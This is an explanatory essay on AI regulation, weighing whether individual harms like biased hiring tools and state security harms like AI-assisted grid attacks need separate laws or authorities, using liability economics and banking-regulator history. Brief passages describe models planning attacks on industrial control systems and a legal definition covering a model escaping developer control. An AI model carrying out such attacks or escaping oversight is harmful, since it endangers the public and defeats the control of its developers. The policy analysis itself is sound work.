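# Separating Individual Harms from State Security Harms in AI Regulation

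## Individual harms, state security harms and what separating them means

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) because it can cause two broad kinds of harm. It can wrong particular people, for instance when an employer's software rejects an applicant on unlawful grounds or a company misuses someone's data. It can also endanger a whole country, for instance when hostile actors use it to attack power stations or build weapons. Some lawmakers have addressed both in a single statute, while others have written separate statutes or given the work to separate agencies. Scholars and officials disagree about which arrangement protects people better, and some argue that a law covering both kinds of harm handles both badly.

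Two cases illustrate the difference. In the hiring case, an employer's screening tool unlawfully rejects job applicants because of their age. Similar disputes have already reached the courts. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, a group of companies that sold English lessons to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), the companies programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. They settled for $365,000. It is doubtful that the software was AI, because the complaint described only a form asking for dates of birth and an automatic rule, as the law firm Seyfarth pointed out. A larger suit, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns tools that compare and rank candidates. More than 15,000 people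 have joined its age discrimination claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday, which supplies hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations, replies that it made none of the disputed decisions, and in November 2026 it asked the judge to break up the group.

In the hypothetical grid case, an attacker uses a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to find weaknesses in the computers that run an electricity network, and then shuts the network down. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, describes an attack of this sort that could bring down a grid within hours. Parts of the case are no longer speculation. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns against several critical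 infrastructure sectors since at least October 2026. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, lists energy among the industries that hackers have targeted with an AI tool called ARTEX. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos tested whether ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems, and that three of them succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The models only had to plan the attacks, not carry them out, and the testers gave them information about their targets beforehand.

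### What counts as each kind of harm

An individual harm is a wrong or loss that identifiable people suffer and for which each of them could in principle seek a remedy. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) treats harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interest, including the breach of a right, and calls it individual when the person who bears it can be identified. Such harms remain individual however many people suffer them. Smuha calls their sum across a group "collective harm", a term that fits the Workday suit, but each of the 15,000 people in that suit still has their own claim.

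A state security harm is damage to a state's ability to protect its territory, institutions and essential services. Most official documents use the term "national security" instead. The damaged interest does not belong to any private person. After a blackout, a shopkeeper may be able to claim for spoiled stock, but not for the government's lost ability to keep hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges running.

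Catastrophic risk is a matter of size. California's law on the most powerful AI models, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has a typical definition. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

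- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

State security harm and catastrophic risk can occur separately, although they overlap and writers often treat them as one thing. A long winter blackout across a whole country would probably qualify as both. The 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife killed 583 people but left no state less able to defend itself. A thief who copies a defence ministry's files on troop positions may do the state lasting damage without killing anyone. That theft would meet California's definition of catastrophic risk only if a frontier model committed it without human oversight and somebody could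 value the loss above $1 billion.

The grid case is awkward too. California's definition counts a model's help to human wrongdoers only when it involves weapons of mass destruction. For cyberattacks, it requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a person directs every step and only takes advice from a model may therefore fall outside the definition, even if the blackout kills many people.

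Ortega's paper shows how easy it is to conflate the two kinds of harm. Ortega calls a sector "security-critical" if its worst accidents or attacks could kill thousands of people within months, and puts nuclear power, aviation, some biological research and frontier AI in that group. The aviation examples are the Tenerife collision and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both killed many people, but only the second was an assault on a state, and a test based on the number of deaths does not distinguish them. A statute aimed at mass casualties may do little about espionage or sabotage, in which case its success or failure is weak evidence about how to regulate state security harms in general.

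The distinction between individual and state security harms is often confused with the one between AI safety and AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes unintentional system failures from the deliberate acts of an adversary. That distinction depends on the cause of a harm rather than its victim, so either cause can lead to either kind of harm. A rival who secretly corrupts a screening tool's training data commits a security attack, but the victims are individual applicants. A grid operator's own faulty control software can accidentally black out a capital city, which is a safety failure that harms the state.

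Some AI harms are neither individual harms nor state security harms. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on markets and behaviour. EU rules largely miss these effects because they concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm. Smuha reserves the term "societal harm" for broader injuries of this kind, such as damage to democracy or equality, which are more than the sum of personal losses. A law that fully addressed both the hiring case and the grid case would still leave out much of this harm.

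### Three ways to separate

Lawmakers can separate the two harms to different degrees. The mildest method is to write tiers into one law. The EU AI Act classes hiring tools as "high-risk" systems with one set of duties, and places the most capable general-purpose models in another class with duties concerning "systemic risk", a term that covers both public security and fundamental rights. The legislature still negotiates, amends and delays these tiers as one package. Such a law is still a combined regime, meaning one law or one authority charged with preventing both kinds of harm.

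A legislature can go further and pass separate laws for individual harms and state security harms. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) compare California's frontier statute with Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which targeted bias in automated decisions about matters such as jobs and credit. Journalists have called both landmark AI legislation, though the two have almost nothing in common beyond the technology. China divides its data rules in a similar way, with one set for personal information and another for "important data", whose leak could endanger national security.

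Governments can also divide the work between authorities without changing the law. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. The department would thus handle the hiring case and the Institute the grid case. This division does not quite separate harms to individuals from harms to the state, because Kyle also gave the Institute fraud and child sexual abuse to study, and both have identifiable victims.

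A parliament can combine these methods, for example by passing two statutes and giving both to the same regulator, or by passing one statute and naming two regulators. In fully separate regimes, each kind of harm has its own definitions, duties and remedies.

### Prior control, liability and compute thresholds

Prior control means rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing, approval or reporting duties. California requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Ortega proposes a stricter requirement that developers write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unacceptable threat, before releasing a frontier system to the public. After release, they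 would have 24 hours to report any event that weakened the argument. Prior control also exists for hiring tools, usually as bias audits or impact assessments. Its drawback, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, is that regulators must predict the harm and may write rules that are too broad.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that it also works in advance to some extent, since a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to avoid them. But liability depends on somebody bringing a claim. Smuha notes that people often do not know that an opaque system has harmed them, and that even when they do, the loss may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. The iTutorGroup settlement averaged less than $1,825 per rejected applicant, and it took a federal agency to obtain it.

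A training-compute threshold applies a rule only to developers who use more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, grant that such a threshold is easy to define and verify, and that it lets regulators step in before anyone has built or released a dangerous system. But they call it a poor proxy for harm. It can cover harmless work that needs a lot of computing, such as climate modelling, and miss harmful systems that need little.

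No compute threshold would cover iTutorGroup's age rule, which needed no training. A threshold makes more sense for the grid case, though it is an imperfect fit. In the Frenos tests, the strongest foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download, succeeded in 36.2% of its attempts, while three models that the testers ranked at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot compare their training compute, but the testers' ranking was at best a rough guide to danger.

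### The claim and its premises

The claim under test is that a combined regime handles individual harms and state security harms worse than separate regimes would. It rests on three premises:

1. The two harms need different legal tools.
2. An authority that pursues both goals neglects one of them.
3. Lawmakers can tell the two harms apart in law.

The premises support different remedies. If the harms only need different tools, one statute with well-drafted tiers can provide them. The case for separate authorities depends on the premise about neglect. Giving one agency two statutes would not cure neglect, because the same officials would still decide where to spend their time and budget. Every form of separation depends on the premise that the harms are distinguishable. Where they are not, some conduct escapes both regimes and other conduct falls under both.

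The claim is also comparative, so evidence that a combined law has protected job applicants poorly does little to support it unless applicants do better under a separate law. A standalone rights law may attract too little political support to survive.

Supporters of separation do not all draw the line in the same place. Ortega wants a regime limited to the most extreme threats to national security, partly to avoid burdening developers of less dangerous systems. Curl and Rozenshtein take no side on particular policies, but they warn lawmakers not to assume that one omnibus AI bill will be enough, and they expect the variety of harms to require many bills. Wang, Barocas and colleagues object to a single framework because it would sideline the people who know each problem best. Specialists in weapons control and in copyright, for example, have different doctrines and tolerance for risk. Their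 preferred boundaries follow uses of AI and established fields of law, so they would not necessarily endorse a simple division between individual and state security harms.

Opponents fear that separating the two will in practice give individual harms lower priority. When the British government renamed its institute, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and other experts saw a turn from safety towards national security. Kyle replied, in effect, that work on bias had moved to another office. Smuha's work offers a more theoretical objection. In Smuha's example, a biased facial recognition system harms the person it misjudges, the group that person belongs to, and everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its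 citizens equally. A law built around identifiable victims would cover the first two harms but miss the third, and a security agency would have little reason to look for any of them.

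## Why the two harms call for different legal tools

The premise that individual harms and state security harms need different legal tools comes from the economics of accidents. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, compared liability with safety regulation, a form of prior control, as ways of making people careful in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984). In his account, which works better depends on who knows the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

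### Shavell's four factors

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people who create a risk, so it works best when they understand that risk better than officials do. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the example of felling a tree in your own backyard. No agency could know as much as the owner about the chance of that tree hitting the neighbour's garage. Regulation works better when a danger is obvious to everyone, such as speeding past a school, or when judging it takes specialist knowledge, as with many environmental and health risks. AI has features that favour each tool. A developer usually knows more about its model than a government does, but an intelligence agency may know more about the people trying to misuse it. An employer that buys screening software may understand it less well than an outside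 auditor would.

Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. Because it cannot lose more than it owns, it has too little reason to be careful. Shavell had in mind dam collapses, explosions and nuclear accidents. A firm also ignores part of the harm if it expects to escape lawsuits. Victims may not sue because their losses are small or hidden, as Smuha describes, because they cannot trace an injury to its source, or because the injury appears only many years later. With a catastrophic failure of an AI model, the main problem is that the firm may be unable to pay, whereas with a biased hiring tool it is that victims may not sue.

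Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts have work to do only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors must check everyone. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can therefore examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. Each case is expensive, however. Shavell's encyclopedia entry *liability for accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. For AI, the comparison depends on how many companies need supervision. Few companies build frontier models, so supervising them in advance should cost far less than supervising every employer that uses screening software.

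Shavell's companion paper puts these ideas into a simple model. A firm spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A firm that faces only liability minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, *y*. The firm's interest matches society's only if victims are certain to sue and the firm can pay in full. A regulator avoids both problems, but it cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the riskier ones.

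In Shavell's example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard under regulation alone required $86.12 of care from every firm. Liability alone did better than that standard when firms had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, the standard did better. In the cases where liability did better, combining it with a looser standard of $70 or $76 improved the result further. Shavell concluded that governments should generally use the two together. The model therefore supports using both tools for each kind of harm, in different proportions.

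### The calculation for two firms

Suppose a firm supplies a biased hiring tool that costs 10,000 applicants $5,000 each, or $50 million in all. Removing the bias beforehand would cost $20 million, so prevention is worthwhile for society. But only one harm in five leads to a successful claim, because most rejected applicants never learn what happened. The firm therefore expects to pay $10 million in claims (10,000 × 1/5 × $5,000), so it saves money by leaving the bias in place.

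Now suppose the law entitles applicants to notice that software assessed them and to an explanation of the result. More of them discover the wrong and can prove it, and the rate of successful claims rises to three in five. Expected liability becomes $30 million, so the firm spends $20 million to remove the bias, and nobody needs to sue or incur legal costs. The firm would make the same choice at any rate above two in five. Courts could get a similar result by raising damages. Shavell's rule is to divide the harm by the probability that the injurer will have to pay, so at the original rate of one in five, each successful claimant would receive $25,000 and the firm would face the full $50 million.

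Now suppose a developer's general-purpose model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, perhaps by helping an attacker black out a country. The expected loss is $100 million a year. The developer is worth $5 billion and can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is at most $5 million a year. A precaution that removed the danger for $20 million a year would save society five times its cost, but a developer that cared only about money would not pay for it.

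Making lawsuits easier to win does little here. If victims had a one-in-five chance of success, the developer's expected liability would be $1 million a year. If success were certain, it would be $5 million, the maximum. Multiplying the damages adds nothing when the developer could not pay even the original sum. An essay in the magazine Noema notes that a company has no financial reason to care about any further harm once the damage is enough to bankrupt it. A loss of $10 billion and a loss of $1 trillion would cost this developer the same $5 billion. The main argument for prior control is that a rule requiring the precaution before release works however little the developer owns.

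The result depends heavily on the developer's wealth. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a $20 billion liability. Each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI was harder to judge, because investors valued it at $300 billion but most of its assets were intangible. These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's revenue, for example, grew roughly eighteenfold between 2022 and 2024. The imaginary $5 billion company may therefore be a poor model for the leading developers.

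Even a developer able to pay $100 billion would face its full expected liability only if a court decided that it shared the blame with the attacker and perhaps with the electricity company. If the chance of that were one in ten, its expected liability would be $10 million a year, still too little to justify the $20 million precaution. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a leading advocate of liability for AI developers, accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that some contributions to harm are too remote to support a claim. Weil's example is a developer that publishes details of its model and so helps its rivals catch up, which pushes the whole industry to take less care.

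### Harms too rare to price

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, and the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that anyone could. Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) takes its title from Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that AI produces such surprises because new abilities can appear suddenly. One model went from failing at logic and mathematics questions to near-perfect accuracy when its developers simply trained it for longer. Testers also find only the abilities they look for.

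Regulators usually weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, and they tend to leave out dangers that nobody can quantify. Kolt wants them to give more weight to the worst possible outcome. This idea comes from the "maximin" principle, under which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Kolt relies on the account of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers maximin a poor guide to most public policy but a useful one when nobody can put probabilities on the dangers. Kolt rejects the stricter precautionary principle, which would put safety ahead of everything else, because going without a technology has drawbacks too.

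Regulating for the worst case suits an AI model that might disable a power grid better than it suits a hiring tool. Auditors can measure how often a hiring tool rejects older applicants, and a regulator can compare the benefit of a fix with its cost. If regulators judged every hiring tool by its worst imaginable outcome, they might ban useful ones for little gain. But if they waited for reliable data on how often AI models disable power grids, they could not act until blackouts had already happened.

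Kolt also explains why market pressure is unlikely to solve the problem. Programmers use AI tools that sometimes write code with security flaws. The people who suffer most are the users of the finished software, who may never have heard of the tool. They would struggle to show that the tool's developer was responsible, and each may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Yet the total damage could exceed what any company or insurer could pay, so one product can create both of Shavell's problems of suit and payment.

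Kolt criticised the draft EU AI Act for relying on product safety law, which in Kolt's view concentrates on dangers to individual consumers. Canada's proposed AI law went further and defined harm entirely as injury or loss to an individual. Kolt's criticism supports the premise that legal tools built for individual harms can miss catastrophic ones. It gives less support to a single separate statute for catastrophic risk, because Kolt recommends varied rules and more than one regulator, so that the failure of one measure does not undo the rest. The final EU Act's separate duties on systemic risk answer part of the criticism.

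### Openness, proof, complainants, remedies and speed

The legal tools for the two harms conflict most directly over openness. Rights to notice and explanation work by spreading information. A hiring firm, for example, changes its behaviour because applicants can find out what it did. But protecting a state often means restricting information. Kolt mentions researchers who adapted drug-discovery models to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. A full public explanation of how such a model worked could help anyone who wanted to do the same.

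*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a strong form of secrecy, in which the US government would classify sensitive AI research much as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. It points out that physicists, led by Leo Szilard, began keeping atomic secrets before the state required it. Around 1940, American scientists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it. Publishing the American result might have corrected their error.

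Applying one disclosure rule to both harms would therefore cause problems. A general right to an explanation could expose details of a weapons-related capability, while a general permission to keep test results secret would let an employer hide evidence of discrimination. Legislators can reduce this conflict by specifying who receives the information. A rejected applicant needs an explanation of one decision, whereas officials can receive the results of a weapons test without making them public. Kolt suggests that developers could audit their own systems and report to policymakers. Some public disclosure also has a place in controlling catastrophic risk, since California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans. One statute can contain different disclosure rules for the two harms, provided that legislators write them separately.

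The US Constitution also limits secrecy. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a cryptographer complained that export rules stopped him from teaching or publishing his encryption algorithm, and in 1996 a federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech. The government withdrew before the Supreme Court could consider the issue, so the law remains unsettled. Mark and Scher think that requiring government approval before a model's release would be easier to defend under the Constitution than classifying research.

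Standards of proof differ because one regime deals with past events and the other with future ones. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused a loss. Rejected applicants can try to prove this with records of what happened, but the employer or the software company usually holds them. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help such claimants. As Kolt describes it, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of certain AI Act duties had caused the harm, and could have ordered the company to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems. The EU never adopted the directive. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats it and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in gathering evidence.

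Easing the burden of proof in this way would not help a regulator trying to prevent a blackout. If it had to prove that a model would more likely than not cause a disaster, it could never act on a 1-in-1,000 risk. Licensing systems avoid this problem by making the company prove that its product is safe. Mark and Scher use the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as models for AI. Requiring every employer to prove that a screening tool is safe before using it would be expensive, and hard to justify where a court could repair most of the damage afterwards.

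The two harms also differ in who can complain. Shavell sees liability's use of victims' knowledge as a strength, and rejected applicants are well placed to say what happened to them once the law gives them notice. When the injury is to a state's defences, the state is both the victim and the only body able to act, and it will usually prefer giving orders to suing for damages. But governments can also misjudge people when they use AI. Weil points out that the law shields many governments from lawsuits and that officials respond more to political than to financial pressure. People wronged by a government system therefore need a way to complain that does not go through the agency responsible.

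The remedies that suit one harm often fail the other. An order to withdraw a biased tool protects future applicants but gives nothing to the 10,000 who have already lost $5,000 each. Damages could repay them, but may be worth very little after a national disaster. Kolt imagines attackers exploiting a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation to carry out an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, which sets off a war. No payment could make up for those losses, so it is more useful for a regulator to act beforehand, for example by refusing to approve a release or demanding better safeguards.

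The main advantage of prior control ought to be speed, since an attack on a power grid may take only hours, whereas victims can still benefit from compensation that arrives years late. But Mark and Scher warn that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and that agencies would need new powers from Congress before they could require approval. Governments also tend to act only after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. Prior control can therefore fail because governments enact it too late or because the technology changes after regulators write the rules.

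### Insurance and punitive damages

Weil argues that liability can address even large risks. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to three scholars who had described tort law, the law under which people sue for wrongs, as mostly a gap-filler until regulation arrives. Weil thinks liability deals directly with the central problem that developers collect the gains from more capable models while outsiders bear most of the risk. By February 2026, Weil's framework had three parts, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk on the subject. Developers would pay for harm without proof of carelessness, they would have to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous, and courts would award punitive damages to deal with risks too large to insure.

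Insurance can give the imaginary $5 billion developer more reason to take precautions, but only up to a point. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover on the commercial market. With that much cover, the developer and its insurers could together pay $25 billion after a disaster, which raises the expected liability from $5 million to $25 million a year. That would justify the $20 million precaution if the insurers cut their premiums for developers that take it. Three-quarters of the expected loss would still fall on other people, and any precaution that cost more than $25 million a year would remain unattractive. Insurance can also make firms less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions, as Shavell explains in his encyclopedia entry.

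Existing policies would not cover the grid case anyway, as Trout considers them almost certain to exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy extra cover, since it would be paying premiums for losses it could never be made to bear. Trout therefore proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally with a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Forbidding a company to operate without insurance is itself a form of prior control, although private insurers rather than officials would decide which precautions to demand.

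Trout thinks the AI industry's main problem is the race for market share and the overconfidence of a young industry, rather than inability to pay. He doesn't expect that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against accidents. Insurers have no stake in the race, so they could insist on minimum safeguards. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout used the example of nuclear power to argue for making developers alone responsible for certain catastrophes, without proof of fault but up to a fixed limit. A limit makes the risk easier to insure but leaves the largest losses uncovered.

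Weil's punitive damages would apply to near misses, in which a model causes a small disaster that reveals the danger of a much larger one. The developer would pay extra for the larger danger. Suppose the imaginary developer's model causes such an incident about once every ten years. To make up the $95 million a year that ordinary liability misses, courts would have to add $950 million to the damages each time. If incidents happened only once every fifty years, the extra sum would be $4.75 billion, almost everything the company owns. If they were much rarer, the company could not pay a large enough award.

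Weil acknowledges that the method fails for dangers that give no warning. In *tort law can play an important role in mitigating ai risk*, Weil adds that developers might learn to prevent the warning incidents without doing much to prevent the larger catastrophe. Weil would therefore concentrate the extra damages on incidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger danger. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout objects that courts and juries would have to estimate how preventing each incident affects the larger danger, that the signal to developers would be weak, and that such a novel use of punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout would prefer the government to act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. Governments already back insurance against terrorism and nuclear accidents.

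Both writers have shown that liability can do more about catastrophic risk than the simple calculation suggests. But most of the improvement comes from measures that take effect before any disaster, such as compulsory insurance and government premiums. Even these measures may do little about an attack by a hostile state, which an insurer would probably call an act of war.

### Audits for individual harms

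The calculation for the hiring tool also has a weakness, because it assumes that notice and explanation will lead more victims to bring successful claims. Discrimination often shows up only when somebody compares thousands of decisions, and a rejected applicant sees just one. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites Black and Latino borrowers who paid an extra $765 million a year in interest because of discriminatory loan pricing. Each borrower could see their own interest rate but not what similar white borrowers were paying. An accurate explanation of the rate might have mentioned income and credit history without revealing anything wrong.

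The same paper cites an analysis of 151 independent audits of algorithms, which found that roughly 8% to 10% of the algorithms' recommendations were potentially harmful. It adds that no system yet tracks AI harms, so the known cases are a minimum. Even with notices, the chance that victims bring a claim for a harm they cannot recognise may stay near one in five or fall well below it. By Shavell's own reasoning, harms that victims cannot trace are a good reason for regulation. Several laws accordingly require employers or developers to assess the impact of their systems in advance.

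The two harms therefore need different tools only in a limited sense. Both may need controls before any harm occurs, but those controls serve different purposes. An audit of a hiring tool can supply evidence for lawsuits, and the auditor can usually publish the results for applicants and their lawyers to use. A test of whether a model can help shut down a power grid has to prevent the disaster itself, because lawsuits afterwards may recover only a fraction of the loss. The testers may also have to share the details with officials alone.

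## What happens when one authority pursues both goals

Since the 1970s, governments have broken up regulators of nuclear power, immigration and banking, partly because they suspected that an authority with two goals would neglect one of them. Several of these regulators had to protect particular people while also guarding against a rare disaster, though none faced exactly the choice between individual harms and state security harms. Their records are much longer than that of any AI authority.

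### Why measurable work crowds out the rest

The standard explanation comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which models an employer and a worker with several tasks. The worker has limited attention, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the others, and the employer can reward only what it can measure. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

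Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it. Sometimes a flat wage is best. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, then reward the first worker strongly without damaging the second one's work.

Suppose an AI authority has 100 officials. Some handle complaints about hiring software, and others test whether AI models could help someone shut down the power grid. For each task, the first 50 officials prevent $70 million of harm a year and the next 50 prevent $30 million, so an even division prevents $140 million. But the minister can count resolved complaints and not prevented blackouts, so he or she bases the budget on complaints. If the managers respond by moving everybody to complaints, the authority prevents only $100 million, even though its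 measured performance has improved.

The minister could solve this by fixing the budget regardless of the number of complaints, or by creating two bodies of 50 officials each. But if the minister later moves money between the two bodies based on their measured results, the grid testers lose their staff anyway, so separation helps only when each body has a secure budget.

Biber (2009), a legal scholar, applied this reasoning to US federal agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. Congress rewards and punishes agencies through budgets and hearings, which are cruder tools than wages. Biber argues that agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones, even when officials sincerely want to do everything Congress asks. The US Forest Service had to look after wildlife and recreation as well as timber, but for decades it favoured timber. It could count the timber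 it sold, whereas rare animals are often hard even to find. An agency can develop better measures, but the service's staff had learned to see timber as their main job and were slow to do so.

Whether an authority neglects one goal also depends on whether the two goals conflict. Biber points out that an agency does better with two tasks if work on one makes the other easier. This may be partly true of AI testing. Engineers who check whether a model will help an attacker could use some of the same software to check whether it treats older applicants unfairly, but they would still have to divide their time between the two.

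The theory does not settle which kind of AI harm a single authority would neglect. Biased hiring leaves records that an auditor can count, so an authority that focused on what it could measure might do too little to protect the power grid. But a minister would get far more blame for a national blackout than for thousands of unfair rejections that nobody noticed, so political pressure favours protecting the grid. The question matters in practice because governments have organised the work differently. The Cyberspace Administration of China has duties of both kinds, while the EU divides them between its AI Office and national authorities.

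Economists most often suggest splitting the agency. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety, and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Japan left both jobs with one body, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. According to a Cato Institute review, Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail* examines that agency as one of three well-known regulatory failures. In 2002 Congress also split the US immigration service into three agencies, because it had to both help immigrants and enforce the law against them.

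Biber nevertheless expects splitting goals between agencies to have limited use, because some goals depend on the same resource. Biber writes that it would be silly to put separate agencies in charge of logging, mining, grazing and recreation on one piece of land. They would need a coordinator, who would face the original conflict. A general-purpose AI model is similar, since an employer and an attacker may use the same model.

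Biber's alternative is to have a second agency monitor the first. The second agency can be limited to commenting on decisions, or it can have the power to block them, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project would drive a species to extinction. Blocking powers protect the weaker goal better but lead to more lawsuits. In AI regulation, an equality regulator could review a security agency's work without either taking on both jobs.

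### Banks and their customers

Financial regulators have tried both combining and separating responsibility for two kinds of harm. A bank can harm individual customers by selling them bad loans or useless insurance, which regulators call a conduct problem, and it can harm a whole economy by collapsing, which they call a prudential risk. Neither is a state security harm, but a banking collapse, like a catastrophic AI failure, is rare and extremely damaging.

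In 1995 Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, published a pamphlet called *Twin Peaks*, which proposed two regulators for all of British finance. A Financial Stability Commission would keep important firms solvent, and a Consumer Protection Commission would police how firms treated their customers. Taylor thought the two jobs needed different kinds of people and later compared the first regulator to a doctor and the second to a police officer.

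The Labour government elected in 1997 merged the existing regulators into a single Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in 1998 and gained its full powers in December 2001. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, and a year later the government had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds.

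Adair Turner, the FSA's chair, published an official review of the crisis in March 2009. The Turner Review acknowledged that the FSA had, in hindsight, focused too much on conduct and too little on prudential work. The FSA's 2011 report on Royal Bank of Scotland found that only one of the 61 major topics that came before the FSA's board between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned prudential risk in banks. The multitask model would predict this, since mis-sold products generate complaints while a bank with weak finances can look healthy until it fails.

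But the Turner Review also blamed a widespread belief that markets corrected themselves, and politicians of the time wanted light regulation. The FSA's attention to customers did not serve them especially well either. Banks sold millions of people payment protection insurance that many could never have claimed on, much of it while the FSA was in charge, and the industry has since paid about £38 billion in compensation. A regulator that performs badly on both goals may simply be too trusting, in which case dividing it would not help much.

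Parliament divided the Financial Services Authority anyway. On 1 April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took over the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over the treatment of customers. The FCA has still failed to protect some customers, even though that is its focus. London Capital & Finance, which had sold risky bonds to about 11,600 people, collapsed in January 2019 owing them £237 million. In 2020 the former judge Elizabeth Gloster concluded in an official investigation that the FCA had not supervised the firm properly.

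In the United States, customers lost out. Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for consumer finance, and most were bank regulators mainly concerned with keeping banks sound. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to ban abusive mortgage lending, but the Federal Reserve issued no broad rules until July 2008, after the market for risky mortgages had collapsed. In 2004 the regulator of national banks went further and used preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to free those banks from state rules against predatory loans. These loans were profitable, so for a time they made the banks look safer.

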